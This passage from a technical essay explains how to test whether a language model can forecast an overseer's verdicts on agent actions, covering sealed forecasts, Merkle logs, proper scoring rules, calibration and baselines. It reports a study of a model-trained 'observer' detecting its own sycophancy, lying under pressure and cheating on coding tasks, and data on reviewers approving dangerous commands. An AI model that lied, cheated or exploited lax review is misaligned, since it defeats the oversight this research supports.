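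Prophet Arena asks language models to forecast future events that people are betting on in prediction markets, where the price of a bet implies a probability. The system adds 20 events a day and logs the models' forecasts at scheduled times before each event resolves (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). Every model receives the same news and market prices, and the market's probability serves as a baseline. By 11 October 2025 the dataset contained 1,367 resolved events, covering 72,136 yes-or-no questions. Yang and colleagues discard forecasts made too close to the resolution. A review test needs a similar cut-off if reviewers discuss a decision before recording it.

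### What to write down

A log entry should contain enough for a stranger to reconstruct what the model was asked and what it answered. The entry for the branch deletion might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Case identifier and hash | Command 412, with a hash of its exact text and description |
| Forecast | 0.30 that the developer rejects it within 24 hours |
| Time | 14:03:07, before the developer saw the prompt |
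| Model version | The exact version and its settings |
| Prompt | The full wording of the request for a forecast |
| Information shown | The command, the review policy and 50 earlier verdicts |

A *hash* is a short code computed from a file. Altering the file changes the code, so nobody can replace command 412 with an easier one unnoticed.

Some decisions apply to the whole test, so the researchers put them in a plan and fix it before the first forecast:

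- the scoring rule, such as the Brier score averaged over all cases
- the baseline forecasters, such as a rule that always states the developer's rejection rate over the previous three months
- the exclusions, such as prompts that disappeared because the software crashed
- the planned number of cases, such as 1,000
- the stopping rule, such as ending after 1,000 verdicts or 60 days, whichever comes first

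The stopping rule matters because scores fluctuate. If researchers test for significance at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, a forecaster with no skill has about a 14% chance of passing, instead of 5%. The Supreme Court project avoided this problem because the Court's term set the end of the test.

### Trying many configurations

Researchers usually test several configurations of a model, varying the prompt, the amount of information and the model version. Suppose they try 20 configurations, none of which predicts better than chance, and test each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 5 configurations the chance is 23%, and with 50 it is 92%.

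If 20 configurations guess at random on 100 cases, split equally between approvals and rejections, each will get about 50 right, but the best of them will get about 59 right on average. A reader who sees only the best result cannot tell that configuration from one with modest skill.

The number of configurations can be much larger than 20. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) evaluates 277,201 ways of combining predictions from a crowd. If that many independent configurations had no skill, nearly 14,000 would pass at the 5% level. The paper's configurations share the same underlying predictions, so they are far from independent and require a more complex calculation. The paper also records how every configuration performed, so the researchers can study the whole set as well as the best performer.

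One remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of configurations tested. With 20 configurations, researchers can require a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.0025, for each. The chance of any false success is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. This only works if they count every configuration they tried, including the ones they abandoned after poor early results.

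Another remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of cases and test it on a different set. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They tried various prompts and settings on one part of the data and kept the best for each prediction method. They wrote down their claims before looking at the rest of the data, which they scored only once, and then published the results for all fifteen methods. One method, which a project reporting only its successes would have left out, simply asked a model how often it would behave in a certain way. The answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with what the model actually did.

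### Sealing a forecast with a hash

The Supreme Court project committed to its forecasts by publishing them, so anyone, including the justices, could read them. In a review test, the overseer should not see the forecast, so researchers can publish only a hash of each entry.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing 0.30 to 0.80 gives a completely different one. There is no known practical way to work backwards from the code to the file, or to find two files with the same code. The procedure has five steps:

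1. The researchers write the entry and add a *salt*, a long random number that they keep secret for the time being.
2. They compute the hash of the entry and salt together.
3. They publish the hash before the overseer decides.
4. After the verdict, they publish the entry and the salt.
5. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the researchers have not changed the entry.

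Without the salt, the hash would not keep the forecast secret. A forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, from 0 to 100. Someone who knows or can guess the rest of the entry can hash all 101 versions and see which one matches, which takes an ordinary laptop well under a second. With a random 256-bit salt, there are 101 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations to try, which is far too many for any computer. Each entry needs its own salt, because opening an entry reveals its salt, and anyone could then use it to guess the forecasts in other entries that share it.

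### Append-only logs and timestamps

An entry could still disappear from a list of hashes on a company's website. Engineers have dealt with a similar problem in web security. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and the organisation that issues them may give one to the wrong party. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that lets anyone notice when this happens. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the experimental specification for the system's second version, notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

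These logs are *append-only*, meaning that the operator can add entries but can't remove or change old ones without detection. They rely on a *Merkle tree*, in which the operator hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. This is the specification's example of a tree with seven entries, here taken to be forecasts:

```
               root
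            /        \
          k            l
        /   \        /   \
       g     h      i     j
      / \   / \    / \    |
     a   b c   d  e   f   |
     |   | |   |  |   |   |
     1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

To check that forecast 4 is in the log, an outsider needs only the forecast and three hashes, c, g and l. Hashing the forecast gives d. Hashing c and d together gives h, then g and h give k, and k and l give a root. If that root matches the published one, the forecast is in the log. Even with 10,000 forecasts, the outsider needs at most 14 hashes along with the forecast.

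A similar check shows that nobody has changed earlier forecasts. When the log contained six forecasts, its root was the hash of k and i. After the seventh was added, the root became the hash of k and l, where l is the hash of i and j. An outsider given i, j and k can compute both the old and new roots, and so confirm that the first six forecasts are the same in both.

When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp as a receipt, and a browser can reject any certificate without one. A review tool could similarly show the developer a permission prompt only after a log has returned a receipt for the model's forecast. Every verdict would then have an earlier forecast, and a missing entry would be obvious.

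Researchers who run their own log could give an entry a false date. An outside timestamping service can prevent this by signing the root together with the current time. A signature on the root covers all the forecasts below it, but proves only that they existed by the time of signing. A daily signature may be enough for pull requests that wait a week for review. For a permission prompt that a developer answers in four seconds, the signature has to come before the prompt appears. The time of the verdict needs to be equally reliable, so a system outside the researchers' control should record it.

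### Second logs and false entries

Laurie and colleagues warn that the operator of a misbehaving log can show different versions of it to different people. Users must therefore trust that operator. Researchers can reduce this risk by sending every root to several outsiders who compare what they received.

Hashes and timestamps can't show whether researchers sealed other logs that they never mentioned. Ten yes-or-no verdicts can come out in 1,024 different sequences, so a dishonest team could seal a log for each sequence and later open only the one with ten correct forecasts. Every hash and timestamp in that log would be genuine. Researchers can make this harder by announcing a single log before the test, along with the number of cases and configurations it will contain. An independent organisation that runs the model itself knows how many forecasts it requested, so it can also check that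 none are missing.

The team could also refuse to open the entries that turned out badly. The plan can remove this incentive by giving any unopened forecast the worst possible Brier score, 1.

A hash preserves what the researchers wrote, even if it is false. For example, the forecast may have come from a different model, or from a person who knows the developer well. Others can run the recorded prompt on the recorded model version and compare the results, although a model's answers often vary and companies withdraw old versions. A timestamp also doesn't show when the overseer decided. If she tells a colleague at noon that she will refuse a command and enters the refusal at two, a forecast sealed at one comes before the verdict but after her decision.

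## Scoring the forecasts

After the overseer decides, the researchers open the log and compare each forecast with her decision. Suppose an agent proposed 1,000 actions and the overseer rejected 30. The model had given 900 of the actions a 1% chance of rejection, and she rejected 9 of those. It had given the other 100 a 21% chance, and she rejected 21.

Accuracy measures only whether each forecast falls on the correct side of 50%, with a forecast above 50% counted as predicting rejection and a lower one as predicting approval. Every forecast here was below 50%, so the model counts as having predicted 1,000 approvals, and it was right 97% of the time. Always predicting approval, without looking at the commands, would be just as accurate. The model's forecasts were more informative than that, because 70% of the rejections were among the tenth of actions with the highest forecasts. Yang and colleagues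 illustrate the problem with an event that has a 60% chance of happening. Forecasts of 60% and 100% have the same accuracy, since both predict that the event will happen, although only the first gives the right probability.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

With q for the forecast and y for the verdict (1 or 0), the Brier score of a single forecast is

(q − y)²

The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is

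−ln q if the overseer rejects the action, and −ln(1 − q) if she approves it

where ln is the natural logarithm. As with the Brier score, researchers average it over all the forecasts and lower is better, although some papers reverse the sign.

| Forecast and verdict | Actions | Brier cost of each | Log cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, approved | 891 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 1%, rejected | 9 | 0.9801 | 4.605 |
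| 21%, approved | 79 | 0.0441 | 0.236 |
| 21%, rejected | 21 | 0.6241 | 1.561 |
| Average | 1,000 | 0.0255 | 0.102 |

Neither average means much without a baseline. Someone who gave every action a 3% chance would have a Brier score of 0.0291 and a log score of 0.135. The model's Brier score of 0.0255 beats that baseline by much less than it beats the 0.25 that someone would get by giving every action a 50% chance.

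The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) proposed it for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* and illustrated it with ten forecasts of rain. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score for a yes-or-no event. The ten forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Some papers still use the older scale, so anyone comparing results needs to check which scale each one uses.

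### Why the score must be proper

Brier wanted to stop forecasters from "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, choosing forecasts to improve their scores. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

The proof that the Brier score is proper takes one line. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability of rejection is p but states q. It expects a score of (1 − q)² with probability p, and q² with probability 1 − p, which gives

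p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster's choice of q does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Every other forecast has a worse expected score, so the rule is *strictly* proper. For the log score, the slope of the expected score with respect to q is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)]. This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = p.

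A linear score, which uses the plain distance between forecast and verdict, seems just as reasonable, but it isn't proper. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

If the chance of rejection, p, is below 50%, the expected linear score gets smaller as the forecast, q, falls, so a forecast of 0% always has the best expected score. For an action with a 21% chance of rejection, the expected score is 0.33 for a forecast of 21% and 0.21 for a forecast of 0%. Across the 1,000 actions, the model would have a linear score of 0.051. Someone who forecast 0% every time would score 0.030 and appear to be the better forecaster.

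The example also shows why the score should be proper even when the model gains nothing from scoring well. An improper score can rank a model that reports its probabilities honestly below a forecaster with no information about the individual actions.

Gneiting and Raftery give a general theorem that covers both scores in their technical report *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007). For the Brier score, an honest forecaster's expected score is p(1 − p), which forms an arch when plotted against p. A forecaster who states q instead has an expected score equal to the height at p of the line tangent to the arch at q. Because the arch curves downwards everywhere, each tangent lies above it except at the point of contact, so a false forecast always has a higher, and therefore worse, expected score. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some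 irregular cases, every strictly proper rule has this structure, with a different curve for each rule. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy had characterised the proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956.

### When rejections are rare

The Brier and log scores both favour honest forecasts, but the log score penalises errors about rare events much more heavily. Suppose the model gives an action a 0.1% chance of rejection and the developer rejects it. The log penalty is 6.9, while the Brier penalty is just under its maximum of 1. If the model had said 1%, the penalties would have been 4.6 and 0.98. The tenfold difference between the two forecasts changes the log penalty by 2.3 but the Brier penalty by only 0.018.

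The effect is visible when other forecasters score the same 1,000 actions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| The model: 1% for 900 actions, 21% for 100 | 0.0255 | 0.102 |
| An overconfident model: 1% for the same 900, 60% for the same 100 | 0.0407 | 0.134 |
| 3% for every action | 0.0291 | 0.135 |
| 0.1% for every action | 0.0299 | 0.208 |

If the rejection rate is 3%, a forecaster that always says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of thirty. Its Brier score is only 3% worse than that of a forecaster that always says 3%, but its log score is 55% worse. The overconfident model does much worse than the constant 3% forecast on the Brier score but very slightly better on the log score, because lowering 900 forecasts from 3% to 1% improves the log score far more.

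*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes such differences with weight functions, which show how much a rule emphasizes each part of the probability scale. Suppose a team takes a second look at any action whose forecast is above some threshold. A proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of the losses from such decisions over all possible thresholds, and the weight function gives the weight on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold c in proportion to 1 ÷ c(1 − c), which is largest near 0 and 1. For forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, the log score puts 29% of its weight on thresholds below 5%, and the Brier score puts 5% there.

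The log score is therefore better when people will act on small probabilities, for example if an agent should ask the developer a question whenever the chance of rejection exceeds 2%. It is also better for testing whether a model can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, which may matter a lot when the overseer approves almost everything.

The Brier score is the better choice when some recorded verdicts may be mistaken, because the penalty for a single case can't exceed 1. If the developer accidentally presses "no" on an action that the model gave a one-in-a-billion chance of rejection, the log penalty is 20.7. Over 1,000 actions, that mistake would add 0.021 to the log average, a fifth of the model's log score, but only 0.001 to the Brier average.

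A forecast of exactly 0 followed by a rejection makes the log score infinite. To avoid this, researchers usually move extreme forecasts to a fixed limit. Turtel and colleagues use limits of 0.001 and 0.999, which cap the penalty at about 6.9. With these limits, a model can't improve its score by distinguishing between risks below one in a thousand, so the plan should specify the limits along with the scoring rule.

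### Calibration and resolution

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for quite different reasons. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

To calculate calibration and resolution, researchers group the actions by their forecast probability of rejection. They compare each group's actual rejection rate with its forecast to get calibration, and with the overall rejection rate to get resolution.

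- **Uncertainty** is r(1 − r), where r is the overall rejection rate. Here it is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291.
- **Calibration error** is the squared gap between the forecast and the rejection rate in each group, averaged over all actions. Here it is 0, because the rates were exactly 1% and 21%.
- **Resolution** is the squared gap between each group's rejection rate and the overall rate, averaged in the same way. Here it is 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.03)² + 0.1 × (0.21 − 0.03)² = 0.0036.

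The total is 0.0291 + 0 − 0.0036 = 0.0255, as before.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the overseer rejects actions, not on the model's forecasts. Zero calibration error means that people can take the model's percentages at face value, but a forecaster who always gives the overall rejection rate, 3%, would achieve that too. Only resolution is evidence that the model can anticipate which actions the overseer will reject, though it can come from something simple, such as knowing that she rejects deletions more often than test runs. Perfect forecasts would have a resolution equal to the uncertainty, 0.0291, so the model achieved about an eighth of what was possible. Comparing a score with a baseline in this way leads to the skill score.

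The overconfident model in the table has the same resolution, 0.0036, because it sorted the actions into the same two groups. But the developer rejected only 21% of the actions to which it gave a 60% chance, which adds a calibration error of 0.0152. Forecasters with this profile are common. Brier reported on 85 rain forecasts in which the forecasters could distinguish wet periods from dry ones, but their high percentages were far too high. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, but only half the time when it was 80% or more.

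Such errors are fairly easy to fix. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction afterwards can improve calibration but not resolution. In the example, replacing every 60% with 21% lowers the overconfident model's Brier score from 0.0407 to 0.0255. A fair test would estimate the correction from earlier cases. This matters for oversight because a model with good resolution can already distinguish the actions its overseer is likely to reject, even if a large calibration error gives it a poor Brier score.

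The correction also makes the parts simpler to calculate. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that calibration error is the original forecasts' score minus the corrected forecasts' score, and that resolution is the constant base-rate forecast's score minus the corrected forecasts' score. For the overconfident model, these are 0.0407 − 0.0255 and 0.0291 − 0.0255. The method also works for other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score splits in a similar way. The model's log score, for instance, is 0.135 for uncertainty plus 0 for calibration error minus 0.033 for resolution.

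Many studies of language models instead report *expected calibration error*, the average absolute gap between forecasts and observed rates, usually calculated after sorting the forecasts into ten bins. A forecaster can do well on this measure and less well overall. In Prophet Arena, the benchmark run by Yang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower expected calibration error than market prices (0.041 against 0.069) but a slightly worse Brier score (0.194 against 0.187).

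The estimates of calibration error and resolution are less certain than the Brier score itself. If a forecaster uses many different percentages, each group contains few actions, and the groups' rejection rates differ by chance. Suppose someone with no skill assigns the 1,000 actions at random to 100 groups of ten, with a slightly different forecast for each group. The estimated resolution will be about 0.0029 on average, almost as high as the model's. The estimated calibration error will rise by roughly the same amount, so the Brier score will hardly change, but resolution reported alone would be badly misleading. With ten groups of 100, the spurious resolution falls to about 0.0003. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* likewise finds that the usual calculation overstates how good the forecasts could become after correction.

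In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) used Murphy's formula to compare five ways of organizing a team of language-model agents to make forecasts. Before the experiment, they predicted how each arrangement would affect calibration and resolution. For example, they expected agents that keep revising until they agree to be well calibrated but to have very little resolution. Three of the five predictions held. However, with only 100 questions, no difference between any two arrangements remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

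### Measuring discrimination

Resolution measures discrimination in the units of the Brier score, so it is hard to compare across overseers. A common alternative is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen rejected action received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen approved one, with ties counted as half. AUC is 0.5 for a forecaster that can't distinguish the two kinds of action, and 1 for a forecaster that gives every rejected action a higher forecast than every approved one.

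In the example, 30 rejected and 970 approved actions form 29,100 pairs. The rejected action has the higher forecast in 21 × 891 = 18,711 pairs, and the two forecasts are equal in 9,678. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (18,711 + 4,839) ÷ 29,100, or about 0.81. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots the share of rejections above each possible threshold against the share of approvals above it. For this model, 70% of the rejections and 8% of the approvals have forecasts above a threshold set between 1% and 21%.

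Researchers should report the AUC because a forecaster with no skill scores 0.5 whatever the rejection rate. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will make mistakes, contrasts the AUC with the Brier score, whose scale depends on how common each outcome is. In Claude Code, for example, users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. Someone who always forecasts the correct rejection rate would have a Brier score of 0.029 on the prompts and 0.238 on the plans. The first score is eight times better, although the forecaster can't tell which prompts or which plans users will reject.

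The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can't replace the other scores. The overconfident model also has an AUC of 0.81, and dividing all its forecasts by ten wouldn't change that. When rejections are rare, a model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. Here, the developer approved 79 of the 100 actions with the highest forecast probability of rejection. A useful report therefore also gives the number of rejections among the highest forecasts. In this case, the top tenth contained 21 of the 30 rejections. With so few rejections, all these figures need confidence intervals.

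### Training models on different scores

Every proper score rewards honesty, but the choice between them may still matter when developers train a model to forecast. Turtel and colleagues tested this by training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with five scoring rules. The questions were about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and each model saw only articles published before a cut-off date. For every training question, the model produced eight forecasts, and training made it more likely to repeat those that scored better than the average of the eight.

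Besides the Brier and log scores, the comparison included the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), and two "beta" scores. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%. The researchers then asked each model for five forecasts on each of 965 new questions. The answer was "yes" for 28.5% of the questions. In this table, higher is better only for AUC.

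| Trained on | Log score | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No forecasting training | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

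Training on any of the five rules improved the Brier score, and most of the differences between the rules were much smaller than that improvement. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUC, while the one trained on the log score had the best log score and calibration. But these results come from one training run per rule. When the researchers trained three models on the Brier score and three on the log score, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and both groups had an average AUC of 0.7395. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average (0.043 against 0.066), although one of them was worse calibrated than one of the Brier-trained models.

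The choice of training score had a more lasting effect on the kind of error. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each forecaster's bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), its noise (random scatter), and how much information its forecasts contained about the outcomes. Across the three runs, training on the Brier score produced more information, while training on the log score produced less bias and noise. Information is more interesting for a test of anticipation, because people can reduce bias and noise afterwards.

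It is unclear how far this carries over to reviews, because the study used one base model and its events were nearly ten times as common as rejected permission prompts. Beta(2,8), which emphasises low probabilities, might perform quite differently on events that happen 3% of the time.

### Getting a probability from the model

All of these scores evaluate a forecast regardless of how researchers obtained it, but different ways of getting a probability from a language model may give different results.

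The simplest way to get a probability from the model is to let it reason and then state a number. This works with any model and lets it weigh the details of the action. But stated numbers are often round, which matters when most of the true probabilities are small. If the model in the example rounded to the nearest 5%, it would say 0% instead of 1% and 20% instead of 21%. Its Brier score would barely change, from 0.0255 to 0.0256, but its log score would become infinite, or 0.114 if its forecasts had a lower limit of 0.001.

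Researchers can also use token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If the model has to answer "reject" or "approve", the forecast is

probability of "reject" ÷ (probability of "reject" + probability of "approve")

Using the probability the model assigns to a certain word as its forecast gives a much finer scale, but some companies don't provide access to these probabilities. The probability that the model will write a word also may not match the chance that the overseer rejects the action, so researchers may have to recalibrate the forecasts on separate cases before calculating a Brier or log score.

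Repeated sampling needs no special access. Researchers ask the model for a verdict many times and use the share of "reject" answers as the forecast. Twenty answers can only give multiples of 5%, so distinguishing a 1% risk from a 3% risk would take hundreds. Even with hundreds of answers, a model that believes there is a 21% chance of rejection might answer "approve" every time because approval is more likely, which would make its forecast 0%.

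A better use of repeated sampling is to ask for a probability several times and take the median. In the study by Turtel and colleagues, taking the median of five forecasts lowered the untrained model's Brier score from 0.1861 to 0.1788. This 0.0073 improvement is larger than the difference in score between most pairs of training rules, so two studies that sample differently may not be comparable even if they use the same model and scoring method.

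*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a large gap between two of these methods. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to take on a separate "observer" role and answer questions about its own behaviour. They tested whether the observer could tell if the model had, for example, given in to a user's opinion, lied under pressure or cheated on a coding task. The observer's average AUC was 0.907 when it answered immediately and the researchers used its token probabilities. The AUC was 0.719 when the observer reasoned first and then stated a percentage, and further training in reasoning raised this to 0.823.

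The paper suggests that the main cause is the answer format, since a stated percentage is coarser than a token probability. This is plausible because coarse forecasts create ties, which make up a third of the pairs in the 1,000-action example. If a finer scale put every tied pair in the right order, the AUC would rise from 0.81 to 0.98. If it put them all in the wrong order, the AUC would fall to 0.64. However, the two conditions also differed in whether the observer reasoned before answering. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to let the observer reason and then use token probabilities for its final answer.

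The study measures how well a model can report or predict its own behaviour, not whether it can predict an overseer's verdict. In one test, which has only 40 cases, the observer decides whether to allow, pause or block a proposed action, as a reviewer would. The correct answer depends on whether the action was a form of cheating, so the test measures whether the observer recognises a fault. The main tests cover answers that the model has already given. On a separate set of 489 multiple-choice questions about answers the model had not yet given, the observer was right 63% of the time, compared with 58% when the researchers asked the ordinary model directly.

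The method used to estimate true rates in training would need to change for reviews. To teach the observer to reason, the researchers had it predict how often a behaviour would occur and scored its forecasts with the Brier score. They estimated the true rate from ten samples and adjusted it so that a behaviour that never occurred in the ten counted as having a 4.5% chance. This adjustment is sensible with so few samples, but if researchers estimated rejection rates the same way for an overseer who rejects 3% of actions, they would train the model to overstate the risk of rejection for most actions.

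Evidence is mixed on whether different methods of obtaining a model's probability generally agree. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which different measures of a language model's confidence correlated poorly, while Yang and colleagues found in Prophet Arena that, for most models, calibration was stable across prompts and methods. The earlier work concerned models' confidence in their own answers, and Prophet Arena concerns public events, so neither result necessarily holds for review decisions. Researchers should choose one method using practice cases and name it in the plan, because each method they try counts as another configuration.

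## Comparing the score with approval rates and simple predictors

A score means little until researchers know what someone with much less information would have scored on the same cases. Meteorologists faced this problem early. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then issued the country's weather forecasts, predicted twice a day whether a tornado would occur in each of 18 districts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the combined results.

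| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley predicted no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado predictions were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right in 2,752 cases, or 98.2%.

Always predicting no tornado produced 51 errors, while Finley made 95. Yet his predictions were informative, since a tornado occurred after 28% of his tornado predictions and only 0.9% of the others. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it treats a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally serious. Suppose instead that a missed tornado is L times as bad as a false alarm, so that each false alarm adds a penalty of 1 and each missed tornado adds L. Finley's total penalty is then 72 + 23L, compared with 51L for never predicting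 a tornado and 2,752 for always predicting one. His forecasts beat both rules if L is between about 2.6 and 117.

Briggs and Ruppert show in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations* that the best uninformed prediction depends on how common the event is and on the loss from a mistake. The same two factors determine the best simple rule for an agent that uses its forecasts to decide whether to ask the developer a question before it proposes a command. If the developer rejects 3% of commands, never asking is better than always asking unless an unexpected rejection is more than about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary question. Researchers should compare the agent's yes-or-no decisions with the better of these two rules.

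### The skill score

For probabilities, researchers usually make the comparison with a *skill score*:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline forecaster's score)

For a score whose best value is 0, such as the Brier score, this is the forecaster's gain over the baseline divided by the largest possible gain. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines skill the same way. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative skill.

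In the example of 1,000 actions and 30 rejections, the well-calibrated model had a Brier score of 0.0255, and a constant forecast of 3% had 0.0291. The model's skill is therefore 1 − 0.0255 ÷ 0.0291, or 0.12. With the log score, its skill would be 0.24, so anyone reporting a model's skill should name the scoring rule.

The choice of baseline matters much more. A forecaster who gives every action a 50% chance of approval has a Brier score of 0.25.

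| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against a constant 3% | Skill against a constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated model | 0.0255 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 3% for every action | 0.0291 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Overconfident model | 0.0407 | −0.40 | 0.84 |

All three look excellent compared with the coin toss, including the one that gives every action the same forecast. Almost all of this apparent skill comes from knowing that rejections are rare. In *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, Baggio and Muzy (2026) predict strong winds and heavy rain, and use the base rate as their baseline instead.

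If we read Finley's "tornado" as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%, his Brier score is 0.0339, and his skill against a constant forecast of 1.8% is −0.90. If he had said 28% and 0.9% instead, his skill would have been 0.14. That figure is slightly too high, because the two percentages come from the results themselves. Still, he could have had positive skill with the same knowledge of the weather if he had expressed his uncertainty.

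### Anthropic's approval and tester data

The most detailed public figures on how often people approve an agent's actions come from Anthropic. In its August 2026 figures, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reviewing each command, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. We can't tell from the rate how much each explanation contributes, because a careful developer whose agent proposed 97 sound commands in every 100 would also approve 97%. This doesn't matter for a baseline that makes the same forecast every time, since it needs only the rate.

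Approval rates change, however. In an earlier post about the same product, Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. If researchers had used the corresponding 7% rejection rate as the baseline for the developer in the 1,000-action example, who rejected 3%, the baseline's Brier score would have been 0.0307. The model's skill would have appeared to be 0.17 instead of 0.12, only because the baseline was out of date.

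In the tester study, 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command planted in their session. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked dangerous commands at the same rate regardless of session length.

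The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt before seeing the command, so the late group may have had more careless reviewers from the start. A forecaster could use the pattern whichever explanation is right, as long as it continued.

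Knowing which of the two groups a tester belonged to would improve a forecast only slightly. If every tester had belonged to one of these groups, about 72% would have had to be in the early group to produce the overall catch rate of 13.6%. A forecaster who knew each tester's group would then have a skill of about 0.025 relative to always predicting that rate. The gain is small because approval was by far the likelier outcome in both groups, even though one caught more than three times as many dangerous commands as the other.

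The testers worked in an artificial environment, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product, so researchers testing another team's reviewers should measure that team's rates instead of using these.

### Why one overall rate is too weak

Suppose a test contains 500 permission prompts, of which users reject 3%, and 500 plans, of which they reject 39%. The overall rejection rate is 21%, and a constant forecast of 21% has a Brier score of 0.166. Forecasting 3% for every prompt and 39% for every plan gives a score of 0.134. This is a skill of 0.20 against the overall rate, although the forecasts don't distinguish one prompt from another or one plan from another.

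The AUC is misleading here too. Most rejections are of plans and most approvals are of prompts, so rejected actions usually have higher forecasts than approved ones, which gives the same forecaster an AUC of 0.77.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary planet that has two islands, one warmer than the other. Day-to-day weather on both islands is unpredictable, so the best possible forecast is always the island's long-run average. When they pooled simulated data from both islands, three standard measures still showed skill, which increased with the difference in climate. For example, if the temperature exceeds a threshold on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, a forecaster who knows only which island a forecast is for has a skill of 0.46 relative to always forecasting the pooled rate.

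Finley's critics had already noticed a version of this problem. According to Murphy, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle objected in 1888 to averaging success rates over "heterogeneous classes of predictions".

Researchers can fix this by giving each group its own baseline. With baselines of 3% for prompts and 39% for plans, the forecaster who knows only the type has a skill of 0. A model with a Brier score of 0.120 on the same 1,000 actions would have a skill of 0.28 against the overall rate but 0.10 against the rates by type, so most of its apparent skill could come from recognising plans. Researchers can also calculate the AUC separately within prompts and within plans, where knowing only the type gives an AUC of 0.5.

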